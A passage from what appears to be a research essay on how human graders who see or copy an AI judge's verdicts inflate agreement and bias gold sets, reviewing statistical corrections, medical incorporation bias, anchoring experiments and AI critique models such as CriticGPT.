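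The increase is only 0.7 points because a grader who copies agrees less often with a colleague who doesn't. At low copying rates this effect dominates, and agreement falls to a minimum of about 73.3 percent near c = 0.18. With 200 answers, chance alone moves the figure by around six points either way, so nobody would notice changes this small. At c = 0.8, agreement reaches 88.6 percent, which a developer could easily attribute to unusually careful graders.

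Copying would show up more clearly if both graders did it on the same answers, such as the longest ones. Their agreement at c = 0.4 would then be 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.745 = 84.7 percent. But the developer would still need to know how often these graders had agreed without AI.

Copying also reduces the benefit of adding more graders per answer. At c = 0.4 with random copying, the errors of two graders have a correlation of about 0.19. The equivalent number of independent votes is the number of graders, k, divided by 1 + (k − 1) × correlation, so five graders would be equivalent to about 2.8 independent votes. Kohli used the same formula to show that nine AI judges were equivalent to only 2.2.

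### Prediction-powered inference

A developer who knows that the judge is too lenient can keep using it and subtract the error. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a formal way to do this. It has two steps for a pass rate. The judge grades everything, which gives a precise but biased figure. The developer then compares the judge's pass rate on the gold set with the graders' pass rate on the same answers, and subtracts the difference:

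corrected rate = judge's rate on all answers − (judge's rate on gold set − graders' rate on gold set)

If the judge passes 70 percent of answers and people would pass 60 percent, the gold set shows a gap of about ten points, and the corrected rate is about 60 percent. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes the result as "provably unbiased". *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) presents a related method whose guarantee holds "no matter the bias in the LLM annotations".

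These guarantees hold however biased the judge is, but they assume the human grades are correct. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) notes that this assumption is common in the literature and offers a way to relax it using several imperfect annotations of each item. That method is motivated by annotators who make random mistakes, which is a different problem from two graders copying the same wrong verdict from the same tool.

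If graders copy a random 40 percent of their grades from the judge (c = 0.4), their pass rate becomes 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 64 percent. The measured gap between the judge and the graders shrinks from ten points to six, so the corrected rate is 64 percent instead of 60. In general, a fraction c of the judge's bias remains after the correction.

Unlike agreement, this result depends only on the tool's overall pass rate, not on s. An unrelated chatbot that also passed 70 percent of answers would produce the same four-point error, even if it and the judge passed quite different answers. A tool that passed 60 percent would leave the average correct, however many individual grades it got wrong.

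### A narrower interval around the wrong number

Copying also makes the corrected rate look more precise. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of the estimate for a pass/fail judge. In simpler notation, it is

p(1 − p)/n + (D − g²)/m

where p is the judge's pass rate, n the number of answers that only the judge has graded, m the size of the gold set, D the share of the gold set on which judge and graders disagree, and g the gap between their pass rates. With large n, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the second term, so the interval depends mainly on how often the graders disagree with the judge. A copied grade never disagrees.

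With 20,000 answers, a gold set of 200 and the model's 32.5 percent disagreement, unassisted grades give a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 percent ± 7.8 points. When 40 percent of the grades are copies, disagreement falls to 19.5 percent and the interval becomes 64 percent ± 6.1 points. A typical interval still contains the true value of 60 percent, but only about 75 percent of such intervals would contain it, rather than 95 percent.

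A larger gold set makes this worse, because the extra grades reduce the random error but not the four points of bias. With 1,000 grades, the interval is 64 ± 2.8, which excludes the right answer. If the sampling were repeated, only about one interval in five would contain it.

With a judge this weak, the correction is worse than ignoring the judge, because the graders' pass rate on 200 answers alone would have an interval of ± 6.8 points. PPI++, a later version, deals with this by choosing how much weight to give the judge, as *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) explains. In the example, the weight that minimises the variance is about 0.32 with unassisted grades and 0.59 with copied ones. A developer would therefore rely on the judge almost twice as heavily because graders had copied from it, and the estimate would still centre on 64 percent.

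Everything so far assumes that graders copy at random. If they copied exactly when they would otherwise have disagreed with the judge, there would be no gap to subtract. The estimate would stay at 70 percent, with an interval of less than one point either way. Perfect agreement would probably make a developer suspicious, but graders who copied in most of these cases could produce nearly the same error with less suspicious figures.

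### The alternative annotator test

Instead of correcting the judge, a developer may want to know whether it can replace a human grader. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure for testing this that needs at least three graders and usually 50 to 100 items.

The developer leaves out one grader and, for each item, checks whether that grader or the judge agrees with more of the remaining graders. A tie counts for both. The judge beats the left-out grader if a statistical test shows that its share of wins and ties is higher than the grader's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the lower cost of AI, and the suggested values are 0.1 against crowd workers, 0.15 against skilled annotators and 0.2 against experts. The developer repeats this for every grader, corrects for running several tests, and accepts the judge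 if it beats at least half of them. At least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues tried.

The procedure compares the judge with the group, so the result depends heavily on whether the group has copied from the judge. With three unassisted graders in the illustrative model, the left-out grader does better on 15.6 percent of answers and the judge on 8.6 percent, with ties on the rest, so the judge is seven points behind. If all three graders copy from the judge at random on 40 percent of answers, the left-out grader does better on only 3.4 percent and the judge on 8.7 percent, which puts the judge five points ahead. With 100 answers and the allowance for crowd workers, the judge would usually fail the test in the first case and nearly always pass in the second.

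The reason is a theorem in the paper, which shows that the optimal judge for pass/fail grades under this procedure always predicts the graders' majority vote. Any judge would therefore be optimal if the graders copied all its verdicts, and its kappa would be 1.

Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could make a judge look good by comparing it with careless graders. They advise researchers to report the agreement between graders and to use a smaller allowance when it is low. They also simulated graders of varying quality, but gave each grader independent errors. Their advice works against careless grading because careless graders disagree with each other. But copying at c = 0.4 leaves agreement between graders almost unchanged, and heavier copying raises it. The higher agreement would seem to justify the larger allowance meant for reliable graders.

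### Dawid–Skene and other models without a known truth

Other methods allow for mistakes by every rater. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate the error rates of several raters when nobody knows the right answers. The analyst provisionally treats the majority verdict on each item as correct and estimates how often each rater departs from it. The analyst then works out the likely verdicts again, giving more weight to raters who seem accurate, and repeats the process until the estimates stop changing. A developer could include the AI judge as another rater, which seems fairer than assuming that the people are right.

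The method requires the raters' errors to be independent given the correct grade, and copying breaks that condition. In the simplest case, the raters are two graders and the judge, and half the answers deserve a pass. The analyst can then calculate each rater's accuracy from how often each pair agrees. For the judge, the analyst converts each agreement rate a into 2a − 1, multiplies the values for the two pairs that include the judge, divides by the value for the pair of graders, and takes the square root. The judge's accuracy is the average of this number and 1.

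With unassisted grades, the calculation is 0.35 × 0.35 / 0.49 = 0.25. The square root is 0.5, which gives the judge's correct accuracy of 75 percent. With random copying from the judge at c = 0.4, the calculation becomes 0.61 × 0.61 / 0.504 = 0.74. The square root is 0.86, which puts the judge's accuracy at 93 percent. The same method puts the graders at 86 percent, so the analyst would conclude that the judge is more accurate than the people checking it. In fact, the judge's accuracy is 75 percent and the graders' is 81 percent.

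No one could detect the mistake from these data, because three raters provide just enough information to estimate the accuracies and none to test the assumption. More raters would allow some checks. However, Kohli found that Dawid–Skene and accuracy-weighted voting recovered at most 11 percent of the accuracy that a panel of AI judges lost because the judges did not vote independently. Kohli studied judges with shared errors rather than graders with a shared tool, but the statistical problem is similar.

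Medical statisticians have tried to estimate the dependence directly, and *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation* (Sunkavalli, 2026) adapts the idea to AI judges. Its formula estimates how strongly the errors in each "anchor", a reference set such as a gold set, correlate with the error that the judges share. The formula needs at least two judges and two anchors, all scored on a continuous scale, but no anchor has to be clean. Methods that require a clean anchor can wrongly classify a contaminated anchor as clean if the one assumed to be clean is also contaminated.

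The formula works in simulations, but only if a single common factor explains all the judges' shared error. Sunkavalli tested two real panels, one human and one AI, and both failed the preliminary check of this assumption. If all the scores are ordered categories, such as ratings from 1 to 5, the data can't identify the correlation, however many anchors there are. A developer who wants to know c will therefore usually have to collect some supervised grades rather than calculate it from the existing ones.

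### Incorporation bias in medicine

Researchers who evaluate medical tests call this kind of circularity incorporation bias. They compare the test under study, the index test, with a reference standard that is supposed to show who has the disease. If the index test is part of the reference standard, the comparison makes the test look too accurate.

*The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* gives an example. Researchers test whether a hand X-ray can predict which finger fractures will need surgery, using the surgeons' decisions as the reference standard. But the surgeons looked at the X-rays when deciding, so the X-rays will seem to predict surgery well even if the surgeons relied on them too much.

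*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* distinguishes this bias from diagnostic review bias, in which the person reading the reference test knows the result of the test being evaluated. For example, a radiologist may search the reference scan more carefully after a positive result. Copying the AI judge's verdict is closer to the first kind of bias, while reading an answer less carefully after seeing the verdict is closer to diagnostic review bias.

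The problem is common even where researchers know about it. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* reviews 18 studies of procalcitonin, a blood test for infections in newborns. In ten of them, the reference standard included a rival test that the researchers were comparing with procalcitonin. Only two of the 18 reported whether the people interpreting one test knew the other's result.

When one of two competing tests is part of the standard used to compare them, the comparison favours that test. The same can happen when a developer compares two AI judges. Suppose that judge A is right 75 percent of the time and judge B 80 percent, with independent errors. B agrees with 71 percent of unassisted human grades, and A with 67.5 percent. If the graders copy 40 percent of their grades from A, A's agreement rises to 80.5 percent and B's falls to 68.6 percent, so the developer picks A, the less accurate judge.

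Medical research also shows a bias in the other direction. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* finds that a test looks less accurate than it is when both the test and the reference standard depend on experts' unreliable readings. Ordinary grading mistakes have the same effect on the judge in the model, which is 75 percent accurate but agrees with unassisted graders only 67.5 percent of the time. At a copying rate of about 0.23, the two biases cancel and measured agreement is 75 percent. That figure would be right only by luck, and it would become wrong if the graders became more careful or more dependent on AI.

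One remedy used in medicine is to have the experts decide first. In *The REFER (REFer for EchocaRdiogram) protocol*, a panel decides whether a patient has heart failure without seeing the two things under study, a blood test and the items in a clinical rule. The panel receives the rule's items only afterwards, and the researchers ask whether the items change its decision.

### Whether the loop runs away

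Developers refit their judges to new grades, so a copied error could pass from the judge to the gold set and back. Dietz (2026) argues in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that when a developer trains or calibrates a judge on contaminated judgements, "the errors compound". The judge could drift further from human opinion with every round.

Random copying alone doesn't produce that result. If the judge again starts out passing 70 percent of answers when people would pass 60 percent, the graders' pass rate at c = 0.4 is 64 percent, and the developer adjusts the judge to match. In the next round, the graders copy from the adjusted judge, and their pass rate is 0.4 × 0.64 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 61.6 percent. The judge's bias goes from 10 points to 4, then 1.6, then 0.64. Each round multiplies the bias by c, so it shrinks as long as some of the grades are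 independent. At c = 0.8, the bias takes about three rounds to halve, and at c = 1 it never changes.

The bias persists if the graders copy from an outside chatbot that nobody refits. If that chatbot always passes 70 percent of answers, the gold set's pass rate is 64 percent in every round, and the judge stays four points too lenient.

New errors can also accumulate. Suppose each update of the underlying model makes the judge two points more lenient. With c = 0.4, the bias levels off at 2 / (1 − 0.4) = 3.3 points, and with c = 0.8 it levels off at 10 points. It grows without limit only if graders copy everything (c = 1).

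Dietz attributes the compounding to concept drift, and the graders' standards could change as they get used to the judge's verdicts. If their unassisted standard moved a tenth of the way toward the judge's in each round, with c = 0.4, the judge and graders would eventually settle at the same pass rate, about 1.4 points above the original human rate. Later rounds would then show no sign that the standard had moved.

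Copying is more serious when it isn't random. Suppose the judge's ten extra points all come from answers like the one about returning a coat, and that graders always accept its verdict on those answers but grade everything else themselves. The overall copying rate is only 10 percent, but the gold set contains no correction for the one mistake the judge makes. The judge will still pass 70 percent of the answers no matter how many times the developer refits it.

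## Experiments that show graders the AI's answer

How much copying distorts a gold set depends on how often graders adopt an answer they can see. Researchers can measure this by giving the same items to two groups of people and showing the AI's answer to only one group. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* reports the most direct test. Hope Schroeder, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collected more than 7,000 annotations from 410 crowd workers. They preregistered the experiment by recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. GPT-4 looked far more accurate when they scored it against labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

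### The same quotes with and without suggestions

The main experiment used 200 quotes from group conversations in which New Yorkers discussed COVID-19 vaccines and the help available during the pandemic. For each quote, a worker ticked which of 20 themes applied, such as family and friends as a factor in a health decision, or mistrust of the vaccine. The task is similar to grading with a rubric, because the worker has to apply written definitions to a text and often has room for doubt. It isn't quite grading, though, because no theme is better than another.

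A control group saw only the quotes. Three other groups also saw the themes GPT-4 had chosen for each quote. The first saw them in a list headed "Suggested tags", the second saw the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI", and the third saw the matching boxes highlighted on the screen. Five people labelled each quote in each condition, and a label counted if at least three applied it. The instructions told the assisted groups that they could use the suggestions, so the experiment tested open assistance rather than secret use.

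| | Unassisted | Assisted by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least 3 of 5 people applied | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that at least 4 of 5 applied | 24% | 56–65% |
| GPT-4's labels that all 5 applied | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing suggestions, and the F1 of 0.79 comes from the group with the plain list. The rise from 8 to 38 percent is in the share of GPT-4's suggested labels that all five people accepted, because the formula in Schroeder and colleagues' appendix divides by the number of labels GPT-4 suggested. They describe it as a rise in full consensus, but it leaves out any label that people chose without GPT-4, so it isn't a general measure of agreement between graders.

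Unassisted majorities rejected 60 percent of GPT-4's labels. If assisted majorities accepted every label that unassisted ones did, they also accepted about 70 to 80 percent of the labels that unassisted ones rejected. Majority voting didn't remove the AI's influence, because all five people had seen the same suggestions.

The F1 scores are the central result. Schroeder and colleagues calculated GPT-4's F1 score for each theme, treating the crowd's labels as correct, and averaged the scores over the 20 themes. GPT-4's average rose from 0.47 to 0.79, even though its labels were the same in both comparisons. When the researchers repeated the experiment with suggestions from Meta's Llama 3.1, Llama's average rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

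GPT-4's F1 rose more on some themes than on others. On the theme of what life would be like after the pandemic, where people working alone already matched GPT-4 well, it stayed at 0.81. On the theme of health education and support from community organisations, it rose from 0.20 to 0.76. Low scores had more room to rise, which explains part of this pattern, but it is still a problem for developers because the suggestions hid the most disagreement on some of the themes where GPT-4 and people differed most.

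They also changed what someone studying the conversations would conclude from the labels. Unassisted majorities found four quotes in which a speaker based a health decision on data, while majorities who had seen GPT-4's list found 19. The reported F1 scores imply that GPT-4 itself applied this label about 18 times, so the assisted count nearly matched its own. (A table in the appendix gives 12, but then GPT-4's F1 against the 19 assisted labels couldn't exceed 0.77, and the reported score is 0.81.)

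### Time, confidence and disclosure

Workers who saw suggestions took longer, although Schroeder and colleagues had expected the suggestions to save time. Unassisted workers took an average of 54 seconds per quote, compared with 66 for those with highlighted boxes and 78 or 79 for those with a list of suggestions. Part of the difference may come from an extra question that asked the assisted groups how helpful the suggestions were. The workers may also have needed time to read the suggestions and compare them with the quote.

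The assisted workers felt more confident and thought they understood the task better. To see whether they were also paying less attention, the researchers had mixed two test questions into each person's work. People failed 11.6 percent of these questions overall, with no significant difference between the groups. The test questions used quotes on which nearly everyone in a pilot had agreed, so they could catch a worker who wasn't reading but were too easy to show whether the suggestions helped or hurt on the ambiguous quotes.

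Telling people that the tags came from an AI made little difference. They rated the tags about as helpful as people who saw only "Suggested tags" did. Highlighting the boxes had a stronger effect, and in this group all five people accepted 38 percent of GPT-4's labels. Potato's inline mode, which has an "Accept" button, prompts people at least as strongly as a highlighted box does.

*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) describes a small study with more reassuring results. Two annotators checked a model's labels for sentiment and emotion on 40 pieces of text, correcting any they disagreed with. They agreed with the model, and with each other, 70 to 80 percent of the time. When the researchers hid the model's labels, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50 percent longer, so the researchers went back to showing the labels.

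This may mean that anchoring is weak when people and the model already read the categories in the same way, as with the post-pandemic theme in the MIT experiment. But two annotators are too few to show much, and they worked without definitions of the emotions, so their standards were loose. The researchers' decision may be more informative than their data. They could see that the model's labels saved time, while a slight fall in agreement looked like a minor drawback of working blind. The fall might equally have been the amount by which the labels had been inflating agreement.

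### If the assistant is a different model

Giving the graders a different model from the judge would probably have reduced the inflation in the MIT experiment without removing it, because GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more than either agreed with people. Scored against GPT-4's labels, Llama's average F1 was 0.62, compared with 0.44 against the unassisted crowd. (The F1 column in the appendix averages only 0.44 for the comparison between the models too, but the precision and recall printed beside it give 0.62, as in the main text.)

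GPT-4's own suggestions raised its F1 by 0.32, about 60 percent of the way from 0.47 to a perfect score of 1. If Llama's suggestions pulled graders equally far toward Llama, GPT-4's F1 against their labels might rise by only 0.09, to 0.56, which is about 60 percent of the way from 0.47 to 0.62. This estimate is rough because F1 doesn't average as neatly as raw agreement, and the real figure could be quite different. Schroeder and colleagues don't report it, but someone could use their released dataset to score GPT-4 against the Llama-assisted labels.

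These models were also from 2023 and 2024. Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, so more of the inflation could remain with a current pair of models.

### Whether the suggestions made the labels better

The unassisted crowd's labels were far from an ideal standard. Before the experiment, the researchers found low to medium agreement among workers, depending on the theme. With 20 boxes to consider, a worker can easily overlook one. If each of five workers has a 50% chance of noticing a theme that is present, the majority will miss it half the time. A suggestion that drew everyone's attention to the theme would then correct the labels, and 0.79 could be a fairer estimate of GPT-4's performance than 0.47.

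The high agreement between GPT-4 and Llama fits this explanation, because two accurate models would match each other better than they matched a noisy crowd. But agreement would also be high if both models misread the themes in the same way. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have applied a different concept of the health education and support theme than people did.

The experiment gives good evidence that the suggestions changed the labels, since the quotes and themes were the same with and without the suggestions. It can't show whether the changes were improvements, because it has no independent set of correct labels. The community workers who wrote the themes had also labelled quotes from the conversations, but Schroeder and colleagues don't compare either crowd's labels with theirs.

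A screenshot of the grading page gives at least one reason for doubt. In it, GPT-4 suggests the theme "Employers" for a quote praising a place that has activities for children and where people can get jobs. The written definition covers employers as a factor in a health decision, but the quote doesn't mention a health decision. The suggestion seems to be based on the word "jobs". This is a single example, and the paper doesn't report how many workers accepted the suggestion, but a hurried reader would find this kind of error plausible.

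To distinguish improvement from copying, researchers need items with known answers and an AI that is sometimes wrong.

### Judging before or after seeing the answer

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants read witness statements and judged how likely it was that a defendant was guilty. In each case, the statements all pointed to guilt or all pointed to innocence, according to ratings by earlier volunteers. Participants also saw the view of a supposed AI system, which the researchers had invented so that they decided when it would be wrong.

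In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged three cases, choosing a high, medium or low probability of guilt. The AI was right about the first two and wrong about the third. Half first saw the AI's view, which they could confirm or change, and then gave their own judgement on a separate screen. The others did these steps in reverse order.

In the case where the AI was wrong, 66 percent of those who judged before seeing its answer were right, compared with 37 percent of those who had already seen it. The AI's answer affected the second group even though it was no longer on the screen when they judged.

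Judging first didn't protect people once they saw the AI's answer. When those who had judged first went on to confirm or change the AI's answer, only 43 percent ended with the right verdict, so at least 17 of the 74 had given up a correct answer. In the group that saw the AI's answer first, 34 percent were right at the same step, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

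The second experiment had 260 participants, nine cases and a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers also removed the more ambiguous statements so that the right verdict would be obvious. The AI's wrong answers still shifted people's judgements by about ten points. When the evidence pointed to innocence, the average rating of guilt was 18 among those who judged first and 28 among those who had seen the AI wrongly suggest guilt. When the evidence pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. About 30 percent of each group got all three cases with wrong AI answers right when they could see the AI's answer.

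For a gold set, the grade to keep is therefore the one graders give before they see the AI's verdict. If the software lets graders revise that grade afterwards and saves only the final version, the developer may lose most of the benefit of asking them first.

Judging before seeing the AI's answer helped more in other experiments that Agudo and colleagues review. Green and Chen asked participants to estimate the risk that defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Participants were most accurate when they made an estimate, saw an algorithm's, and then made another. The results averaged over good and bad advice, so the benefit of the good advice could outweigh the harm of the bad. Buçinca and colleagues looked specifically at wrong advice in a task about carbohydrates in food, and found that people who had judged first did better and followed the AI less often.

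### Hedging instead of agreeing

In the first experiment in Agudo's study, 25 of the 150 participants accepted the AI's wrong answer. In the second, 24 percent of those who saw the AI's answers first accepted at least one of the three wrong ones, as did 21 percent of those who judged first. These results don't support the University of New Hampshire post, which cites the study as evidence that people who see a judge's answer first usually end in "blind agreement".

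Most of the errors came from people who chose an answer between the AI's and the right one. In the first experiment, 58 participants gave the right verdict after seeing the AI's answer, and 25 accepted the AI's wrong one. The other 67 must have chosen "medium", the only option left. A grader who has to choose between pass and fail has no middle option, and the experiment doesn't show which of the two these people would have chosen. On a rating scale, a grader could reject the judge's score and still give one that was too close to it.

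People might accept an AI's answer outright more often at work than in a laboratory. Agudo and colleagues modelled their task on RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials who use it reportedly disagree with it only 3.2 percent of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how much they defer to it, because we don't know how often they would have agreed without seeing its prediction.

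Some annotation projects have changed what annotators see or when they see it. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that classifies speakers from what they write in several languages, shows annotators a model's output only after their first judgement. The output helped catch omissions. For example, the model correctly identified an Italian speaker as vegetarian from a remark that something didn't look vegetarian, which annotators had overlooked. An expert settled disagreements between annotators and models, but this kind of review can't catch cases where both made the same error.

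*Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a method for extracting information from historical documents, shows reviewers two conflicting AI outputs instead of a single suggestion. This should make reviewers less likely to defer to either one. It can't help when both models make the same mistake, because then there is no conflict for the reviewer to settle.

### More accurate grades that miss more of the judge's errors

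AI suggestions can improve grades on the items the AI gets right and worsen them on those it gets wrong. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026), a review of how education researchers label data, cites a 2024 study by Wang and colleagues to report that showing people a model's labels can reduce their accuracy when the model is wrong, because they may adopt its answer uncritically.

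*It's Not Just Labeling* (2025) describes what appears to be the same study much more favourably. In this account, the model labelled each item and explained its choice, a separate program picked out the labels that were probably wrong, and people redid them. Working with the model's explanations significantly improved the labels. The two descriptions are compatible, since a method can help overall and still do harm on the items where the model fails. But such a system sends people those very items, so it matters a great deal whether they see the model's wrong label when they start.

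Agudo's first experiment shows how the two effects can combine. On the two cases where the AI was right, 63 percent of the people who had seen its answer got both right, compared with 35 percent of those who judged first. If a person's chance of being right was the same on each of these cases, it was roughly 80 percent with the AI's answer and 59 percent without it. On the third case, where the AI was wrong, the share of people who caught its mistake fell from 66 percent without its answer to 37 percent with it. Averaged over all three cases, seeing the AI's answer would have raised accuracy slightly, from about 62 to 65 percent.

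A gold set is meant to find the judge's mistakes, and the graders would find far fewer of them. A developer who looked only at the graders' overall accuracy would miss this harm. The benefit in this example is also less certain than the harm, because in the second experiment, which had more cases and a finer scale, the AI's right answers produced no significant improvement, while its wrong answers still pulled people away from the evidence.

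### Whether expertise protects

Crowd workers have little reason to trust their own reading over a confident suggestion, and Schroeder and colleagues note that experts might resist more. The largest recent test of expert graders, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), is a preregistered experiment with 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece.

Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, already marked right or wrong, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw an exercise with four right answers, which deserved an 8, so the proposed grade was too harsh. The others saw one with a single right answer, which deserved a 2, so the grade was too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the grade came from either a colleague or an algorithm, and asked what grade the work should get.

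When the proposed grade was too harsh, the teachers' own grades were off by an average of 1.4 points if they thought a colleague had proposed it and 1.6 points if they thought an algorithm had, a difference of 14 percent. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas et al. estimate that the AI label added 0.3 points to the error, or 22 percent of the average error with the colleague label. When the proposed grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

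The AI label therefore had a fairly small effect, and only in one direction. The size of the teachers' errors is more worrying. They missed the correct grade by 1.4 to 1.9 points on average, even though the proposed grade was only three points off and they could work out the correct one by counting ticks. But all of them saw a proposed grade, so the experiment can't show how much of this error came from anchoring. Some teachers may instead have given credit for effort or valued the five answers differently.

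More education didn't seem to protect teachers from the effect of the AI label. The label's effect on harsh grades was clear among teachers with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, but not among those with only a bachelor's degree or those less confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues warn that some of these group differences are uncertain. Their explanation of the main effect is even less certain. They attribute much of it to the algorithm's perceived ability, yet teachers rated the algorithm as less able than a colleague whether the grade was harsh or lenient. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so they may partly have been justifying their choice.

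There is less evidence from other professions, and most of it is second-hand. Agudo and colleagues cite Lyell and colleagues' study of drug prescribing, in which errors rose by 56.9 percent when a support system wrongly advised against a drug. They also cite earlier work by Green and Chen to justify using ordinary people in their own experiments, arguing that professionals in the justice system behave the same way.

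Experts can also be influenced before they grade anything. According to Schroeder and colleagues' summary of *The LLM Effect* (Choi and colleagues, 2024), analysts who were asked to list the topics in a body of text produced different topics if they had seen a language model's list. Experts who start a rubric from a model's draft, as EvalGen's users did with GPT-4's criteria, may be influenced in the same way.

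Help from an AI doesn't necessarily make skilled people more accurate either. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) compared teams that assessed whether published results in quantitative social science could be reproduced. Teams that worked with AI did better than teams led by AI, but no better than teams without it. This accuracy result doesn't show whether the assisted teams made the same mistakes as the AI.

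No published experiment seems to have asked expert graders to assess AI outputs with and without seeing a current model's verdict. The MIT experiment used crowd workers and a 2023 version of GPT-4, Agudo's AI was fictitious, and the Greek teachers saw a grade the researchers had chosen. A better model would give graders fewer wrong verdicts to copy. But its remaining mistakes would probably be harder to spot than a 5 out of 10 beside four correct answers, and graders who had found it reliable would have less reason to look for them.

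## Experiments in which AI help makes graders better

Most people can judge a short witness statement or a student's marked exercise without help, but even a careful grader may miss a security hole in a program or one false claim in a long technical answer. If none of the graders can see such errors, the gold set will be wrong even though it is independent of the AI judge.

### What unaided graders miss

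Suppose 20 out of 100 programs contain a bug that the graders never notice, so they pass all 100. A judge that catches all 20 bugs and passes the other 80 programs will agree with the graders 80 percent of the time, while a judge that passes everything will agree with them 100 percent of the time. A developer who picks the judge that agrees most with the graders would choose the one that passes everything, even though no grader had used AI.

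Random mistakes are less harmful, but they make differences between judges harder to detect. If graders give the right pass/fail verdict only 60 percent of the time, and their errors are independent of the judge's, a judge that is 75 percent accurate will agree with them on 55 percent of answers, and a judge that is 90 percent accurate will agree on 58 percent. A gold set of 200 answers is too small to show that difference reliably.

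McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, argue that typical people can no longer evaluate language models' outputs consistently without help. They studied contractors who reviewed code for OpenAI and had a median of five years' experience with Python. The contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example and could run the code and look things up, but they caught far fewer planted bugs than ChatGPT did. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the contractors listed fewer problems, and partly because they didn't know particular software libraries or because the bugs were hard to find. They add that some people could surely beat the models, so the argument is about the graders whom developers typically hire.

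*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from other tasks. Crowd workers answered questions on science, long documents, factual claims and deception. Their majority answer was right on 50 percent of 952 questions, compared with 69 percent for GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. Experts would probably have done better, because some of the questions were graduate-level science.

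*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support human agency, compared crowd workers with an AI judge, OpenAI's o3. The 468 workers assessed 900 responses, with about five assessments per response. The judge's scores agreed more closely with the average human score (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement) than individual workers' scores agreed with the average of their colleagues (0.32). When the researchers read the cases where o3 and the workers disagreed, they tended to agree with o3. That suggests the workers were noisy graders, but the responses had no known correct scores, so o3's scores may only have matched the researchers' own preferences.

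### Planted errors and critique models

Researchers can create items with known answers by planting errors and recording them. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, had people write summaries that each contained a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw. Other people then looked for flaws, some with access to eight critiques written by a language model. People found the planted flaw 45 percent of the time with the critiques and 27 percent without them.

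The people who wrote the misleading summaries also checked the other flaws that reviewers reported. They considered 71 percent of these flaws valid when reviewers had AI help and 73 percent valid when reviewers didn't, so the extra flaws reported with help were about as likely to be real.

The results for ordinary summaries written by the model are harder to interpret, because nobody knew what ratings those summaries deserved. Reviewers with help found fault with 78 percent of them and gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, while reviewers without help found fault with 54 percent and gave an average of 5.6. The lower ratings may have been more accurate, or a list of complaints may have made the reviewers too harsh.

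McAleese and colleagues applied the same idea to code. Contractors edited programs written by ChatGPT to insert subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. To make the bugs hard to find, the contractors were supposed to check that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. The researchers then collected critiques of the programs from people, ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find faults. Contractors rated the critiques with the bug descriptions to refer to, but without knowing who or what had written each critique. CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers.

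For OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), researchers gave some reviewers a form that CriticGPT had already filled in. The reviewers could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. OpenAI reports that a second contractor preferred these reviewers' critiques to those of unaided reviewers more than 60 percent of the time.

This is the main result in favour of assisted review, but it measures a preference between two written critiques, so it doesn't show how much more accurate a pass/fail grade would be. It is easy to confuse with another figure, 63 percent, which the paper and OpenAI's post describe differently. The paper's abstract says contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time on naturally occurring errors, while the post says that is how often they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's.

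### Invented bugs

A critique that lists more problems is more likely to include the real one, but also trivial or imaginary ones. McAleese and colleagues found that models that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones. They built a search procedure that lets a developer choose between longer critiques and more accurate ones, but they didn't know which balance would help graders most. Reviewers who worked with CriticGPT reported fewer invented or trivial problems than CriticGPT did alone, but more than unaided reviewers did. OpenAI acknowledges that people sometimes give wrong labels after seeing an invented problem.

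Planted bugs are a poor test of this harm, because if every program contains a bug, a reviewer who fails everything gets a perfect score. The test also needs programs known to be sound, so that researchers can count how often a false critique makes a reviewer fail one.

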